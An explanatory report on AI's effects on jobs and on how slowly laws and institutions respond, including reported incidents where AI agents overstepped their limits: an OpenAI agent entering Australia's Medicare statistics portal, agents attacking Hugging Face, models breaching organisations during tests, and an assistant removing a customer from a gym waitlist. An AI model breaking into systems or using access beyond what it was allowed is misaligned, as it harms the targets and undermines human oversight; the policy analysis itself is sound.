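Many jobs exposed to AI can also be done from home, so most of the evidence for separating the two causes comes from jobs where only one applies. AI can do many of the tasks of bank tellers and receptionists, who have to be on site, but fewer of those of family therapists, who can work by video. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew more slowly in AI-exposed occupations whether or not the work could be done from home. They also tried to replicate Lambert and Schindler's method on the payroll data, and AI exposure still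 predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They think the results differ because of the data. The payroll records contain workers' ages, while Lambert and Schindler inferred seniority from people's positions and work histories.

Other researchers have found no clear effect of AI on workers. The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI (Temple University, *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and total employment. The Economic Innovation Group's *All Quiet on the AI Front* used five measures of AI exposure and found no clear signs of disruption.

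Studies of total employment don't contradict the payroll findings, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, so even a sharp fall in their employment barely changes the total. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) argues that AI is unlikely to be driving the general weakness, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, far fewer of whom work in exposed occupations. That is a good reason not to blame AI for all of young workers' problems, but it doesn't explain why those in exposed occupations have done worse than the rest.

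AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some occupations, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. Remote work and AI may also have combined to reduce it. The Harvard economist David Deming thinks remote work is the more likely cause of the early decline, but he also argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that remote work turned routine office tasks into digital pieces that a machine could later handle.

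If beginners are losing jobs because of remote work, firms could learn to train them at a distance or ask them to come into the office more often. If AI is doing the work that firms used to give to beginners, better management won't bring those jobs back, and each stronger model could remove more. Firms would eventually run short of experienced staff, since today's beginners are the only source of them. Brynjolfsson told the Washington Post that he worries about a labour market "quietly closing the on-ramp for people starting their careers".

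### Who could cope with losing a job

If dismissals do follow, some workers have much better means of coping than others. Manning and Aguirre ranked 356 occupations, which cover about 96% of American workers, by what they call adaptive capacity. Their index combines four things:

- **Savings:** the typical worker's wealth after subtracting unsecured debt and leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses, which are hard to sell quickly.
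- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or older, which lowers the score.
- **Transferable skills:** how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
- **Local job density:** how many workers there are per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation live, as a rough guide to how many other employers are nearby.

The index puts the four measures on a common scale, averages them with equal weights, and converts the result into a rank from 0 to 100. If an occupation scores 14, its average worker is better placed than only 14% of American workers.

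Workers in the more exposed occupations tend to score higher on capacity to adapt. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. But 6.1 million of the 37.1 million, or 4.2% of all workers covered, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. About 5 million of these workers are general clerks, general secretaries or medical secretaries. According to reports of the findings by Brookings, 86% of the 6.1 million are women.

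| Occupation | Tasks exposed to AI | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks (general) | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

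AI could affect many of the tasks these 6.1 million workers do, but that does not mean they will lose their jobs. The figure also does not measure how many workers would struggle, because the index only ranks them against one another. There would be a bottom quarter even if every worker had ample savings, and a long spell without work might still ruin workers in the quarter above it.

Averages for an occupation can also mislead. A 23-year-old web designer with student debt gets the same near-perfect score as a 45-year-old colleague with large savings. The index rates older workers as more vulnerable, which fits the research on dismissals. So far, though, the weakness in AI-exposed jobs has mostly affected people just starting out, many of whom had no job to lose because no firm had hired them.

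Manning and Aguirre point to a more basic limit of their four measures, which come from research on past job losses, most of which left other occupations intact. A secretary whose skills suit other office jobs would have an advantage if one employer closed, but very little if AI took over office work everywhere. If many clerical workers moved into child care, which has low exposure to AI, they could also push down pay for people already doing that work.

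Workers with high exposure to AI and low capacity to adapt are spread quite evenly across the country. They hold between 3.1% and 5.2% of jobs in 90% of the 927 urban areas that Manning and Aguirre examined, with the highest shares in college towns and state capitals. AI is therefore less likely than Chinese competition to ruin particular towns. When that competition closed a factory, local shops lost customers too. But workers displaced by AI would gain less by moving, because the same jobs would be disappearing elsewhere.

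### How people say it feels

People can be alarmed by a change that economists can barely detect. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes graduates who blame AI for their trouble finding work, but the economists OPB consulted disagree about whether they are right. Applicants rarely learn why an employer turned them down, so their views show how worried they are but are poor evidence of what caused the shortage of jobs.

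The worry was widespread before the events of 2026. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. Concern grew while AI went from a specialist subject to a tool that hundreds of millions of people used, although Altman's account suggests it should have fallen as people got used to the technology.

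Familiarity could calm the people who use AI most. In an earlier Pew survey, 47% of AI experts were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public. But people who like AI are more likely to make a career of it, and experts also earn their living from it, so this gap is weak evidence that using AI makes anyone less anxious. Young adults had heard more about AI than older people, but about six in ten of those under 30 expected it to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with about four in ten of those 65 and over.

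To find out whether using AI makes people worry less, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after they start using it. They would also need to track those people's jobs, since someone can use AI every day and still lose work to it.

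## How quickly governments and other institutions respond

Workers who lose their jobs to AI may need retraining or income support, and governments often provide these only after a problem has become obvious. The American sociologist William Ogburn named this kind of delay "cultural lag" in 1922. He argued that tools and machines tend to change before laws and customs do. In one of his examples, machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers by about 1870, but states began to pass laws guaranteeing compensation only around 1910. Until then, an injured worker usually had to sue and prove that the employer was at fault.

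Institutions respond late because somebody has to notice the problem, somebody with authority has to decide what to do, and an institution needs enough skilled staff to enforce the decision. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar cycle, in which people assess a risk, compare possible responses, carry one out and check whether it worked. The paper points out that knowing about a harm isn't enough, since societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the danger. Researchers in Britain published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in 1950, but England didn't ban smoking in enclosed workplaces until 2007.

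### Laws that take years to apply

The European Union has taken longer than lawmakers planned to build the capacity to enforce its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Many of its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts from August 2027 to August 2028.

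The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities (Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Without the standards, a developer could know that its system had to be accurate and secure but not which tests would count as proof. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the EU was not backing down and wanted the standards and guidelines in place first (TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer cited in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought the original deadline had been practically impossible to meet.

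The EU agreed on the delay comparatively quickly. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). European lawmakers can therefore change a deadline in about eight months, but legislation alone can't supply the missing standards or trained inspectors.

If the new date holds, the main high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act. Many systems will be exempt even then, because the duties generally apply to a system already on the market by December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Companies therefore have a reason to release products early and avoid significant design changes later.

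Other parts of the Act took effect sooner. Bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The 2021 proposal had no duties specific to those models. Legislators wrote most of these duties after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they took effect less than three years later. Parliaments can respond faster to a new technology when they are already considering a suitable bill.

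New York took less time, partly because its law covers only a few large developers. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The law requires those developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours of identifying them. In Illinois, an audit requirement starts in 2028.

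### How many doublings fit into a delay

Recent estimates suggest that METR's time horizon doubles about every four months. At that rate, AI could handle tasks 16 times as long at the end of the EU's 16-month postponement as at the start. With a doubling time of seven months, which is closer to the average since 2019, the increase would be about fivefold. Over the 40 months between the Act's entry into force and December 2027, the time horizon would grow about 1,000-fold at the faster rate and 50-fold at the slower one.

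These numbers measure the length of tasks, mostly in software, rather than harm. If a skilled person would need 12 hours to break into a hospital's network, a model whose horizon grows from eight hours to 16 becomes much more dangerous to that hospital. The same doubling may make no difference to how fairly a program ranks job applicants. Narayanan and Kapoor found that many programs that make decisions about individuals use simple statistical methods that are decades old. For people such a program treats unfairly, the postponement adds 16 months of unfair decisions but doesn't make those decisions 16 times worse.

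Laws don't necessarily go out of date when AI models improve. A right to have a person review an automated refusal would be as useful with a model from 2028 as with one from 2024. Rules that depend on technical thresholds go out of date faster. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. As algorithms get more efficient, a new model could be as capable as one at that threshold but take far fewer calculations to train, so the presumption wouldn't cover it. The Commission can change the threshold, but someone has to notice that it is outdated first.

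### An 83-day wait for a warning

Incidents can show delays that don't appear in legal timetables. In June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The table adds two later dates from the public record.

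| Date in Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
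| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for a law | 144 |

Nearly two thirds of the 83 days passed before OpenAI recorded what happened. It found the incident only by reviewing billions of test and training runs after learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach on its own (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

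OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said staff had treated the incident as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. They emailed an inbox meant for public tip-offs, where the message sat unread for almost 36 hours.

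The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). But his government took nine days to pass the news from Services Australia to his office. OpenAI says the agent did not access any personal health records, and Albanese later called the direct consequences minor. If the agent had disrupted payments to patients, someone would probably have noticed much sooner. Long delays are most likely with breaches that cause no visible disruption, which can still matter if an intruder copies data or leaves a way back in.

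Disclosure was much faster after the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report, and by Sibenco's account it said so publicly the next day, eight days after the attack ended. The main difference was that Hugging Face had itself noticed the attack. Anthropic's disclosures that month also suggest that the target's awareness matters. On 30 July the company reported that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests dating back to April, so the earliest case had gone unreported for at least three months.

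By October, OpenAI was monitoring models in real time during tests, and it told the state government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. The delay had been 83 days a few months earlier, so this is evidence that institutions can learn quickly, though it doesn't show how many breaches the new monitoring misses. OpenAI was also still spending more than $500,000 a day checking older runs, which went back to November 2025 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). It had told over 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

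Australia's lawmaking sped up less, and the breach seems to have changed the planned law's content more than its timing. The government had dropped its preference for voluntary standards before it knew about the breach, and expected to legislate early in 2027 (White & Case's *Australian AI Update*). It had set up an office on 15 July to prepare the standards, with data centres and copyright prominent among its tasks, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. In November the government added a safety regulator, independent testing of models and mandatory incident reports to its plans. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no start date and did not define which companies the duties would cover.

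### The adaptation buffer

Governments and companies can prepare for some dangers before a law is ready. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a few leading models and its wide availability. During this time, defenders can see what criminals will soon be able to do. Defenders can then, for example, help power and water companies improve their security, or use the strongest models to build defensive tools before attackers have equally good models.

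Toner, who used to sit on OpenAI's board, prefers this to keeping dangerous capabilities out of everyone else's hands forever. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. She compares this to a world where nuclear bombs need less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective each year.

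The buffer is short, though. Epoch AI estimates that models anyone can download are about four months behind the best ones, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimates a gap of four to seven months on its cybersecurity tasks. The 83 days before OpenAI's email would have taken up more than two thirds of a four-month buffer, and the eight months the EU took to change a deadline would have been twice as long as the buffer.

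A government that starts writing a law when a dangerous capability first appears will therefore almost certainly be too late. It can still publish warnings, repair its own systems and release money that parliament has already approved. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, published advice about the case the next day. The Australian government also told its departments that AI was shortening attacks from days to hours. It told them to fix long-neglected security basics, which they could do without access to the most advanced models (iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*). Governments can issue advice this quickly because it needs no vote, but a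 hospital or small business is free to ignore it.

Four months is also only an average across many tests, and a particular capability may spread faster or more slowly. A downloaded model may need expensive servers, which a well-funded gang can rent but a teenager probably can't. Toner says that what once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Criminals can also use a leading model on the day a company releases it if they find a way round its safeguards, so there may be hardly any buffer against them.

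Toner suggests two ways to give institutions more time to prepare. Companies can delay the release of new capabilities, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Researchers can also get better at predicting what the next models will do. If researchers learn from tests six months in advance that leading models will be able to find flaws in hospital software, and downloadable models gain that ability four months after the leading ones, hospitals have ten months to prepare instead of four.

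She acknowledges that this may not always be enough. If several new threats arrived within a few years, during an economic or political crisis, she wouldn't "particularly like our chances". A new technique could also suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She is much less hopeful that gradual adaptation would help against AI that escapes human control, since people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

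### Acting after AI has spread

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to work out what defenders could do with the time they have. They divide the path from an AI system to the damage it causes into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. A company can interrupt the first two by not building a capability or by restricting access to it. Adaptation, which means reducing the damage from AI that has already spread, covers the other three.

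Bernardi and colleagues describe three ways society can limit harm from AI. If criminals might use AI to attack a hospital's computers, governments can discourage them by agreeing to prosecute such attacks across borders (avoidance). The hospital can use AI to find and repair its weaknesses first (defense). If an attack still succeeds, backup systems and a rehearsed repair plan can keep patients safe (remedy).

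They expect adaptation to matter more as training gets cheaper. The computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Lower costs let more developers train such models, and governments can supervise a handful of developers much more easily than thousands.

The framework doesn't settle which measures are worth taking. Remedies can also only do so much. They can restore a hospital's records from a backup, but they can't reverse harms such as deaths from an engineered pandemic. Delay can make a remedy harder too. Bernardi and colleagues warn that mass unemployment could cause instability that would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation. Their remedy for losing control to AI decision-makers is to take power away from the harmful ones, which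 assumes that people still have enough influence to do it.

### Agreements made in weeks

In September 2026, companies and governments took three steps within 17 days, much faster than any of the laws. None of the three steps was legally binding.

The first was Anthropic and OpenAI's pledge to admit embedded outside evaluators, who could shorten the time before other people learn of a problem. If an evaluator had seen OpenAI's record of the Medicare breach on 12 August and been free to contact the Australian government, the warning could have arrived 29 days earlier. An evaluator would have helped less in the 54 days before that, because a few people can't read billions of runs and would depend on the company's monitoring. Their usefulness also depends on whether they can report an incident without the company's permission.

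On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The direct line that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 is a good precedent. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the American government had taken nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power network by accident, a quick explanation could keep China from treating it as a deliberate attack. But the channel can't help with incidents that nobody has discovered, and a government may not want to admit to a failure that reveals what its companies can do.

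Four days later, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to oversee safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It may be most useful for getting companies used to audits that a later law could require. It would do harm if governments treated it as a reason not to pass such a law, since a company can abandon a voluntary promise when competition gets tougher, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

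### What hasty rules can cost

Slow lawmaking can prevent mistakes. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real because they postpone the duties without fixing them. If she is right about the duties, applying them on time would only have caused the damage sooner. Because the original date was unrealistic, companies that prepared early spent money sooner than they had to. Those that waited were rewarded and may be tempted to wait again, even though the new dates are fixed and don't depend on when the standards are ready.

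Kapoor and Narayanan point to how much effort more drastic measures require in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They think nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. There is no comparable bottleneck for a model that people have already downloaded.

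Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* proposes making companies legally liable for what their AI does and leaving them to work out how to prevent harm. Lawmakers then don't have to predict the technology, so the rules should last longer. Australia is considering something similar, a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). But courts act after the damage, often years later, and they can't act on a breach that nobody discovers. No company could pay for a large enough disaster, either.

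Requiring companies to report incidents would address that last problem, and OpenAI says it would support this. It is one of the safer rules to introduce quickly, because if officials set the threshold too low and receive thousands of trivial reports, they can raise it. The harder problem is that a company may look less carefully for breaches if prosecutors can use its reports against it. The review that the Australian government commissioned after the Medicare breach recommended exploring protections for those who report, but Piper Alderman points out that the November announcement didn't address limits on how the government may use the information.

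Governments also need people to read the reports and test the models. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the government's plan, "Where are those people?" A government can start hiring and training them before parliament has agreed on the rules. That would shorten the stage that delayed the EU, and the staff would still be useful even if the first version of the law turned out to be wrong.
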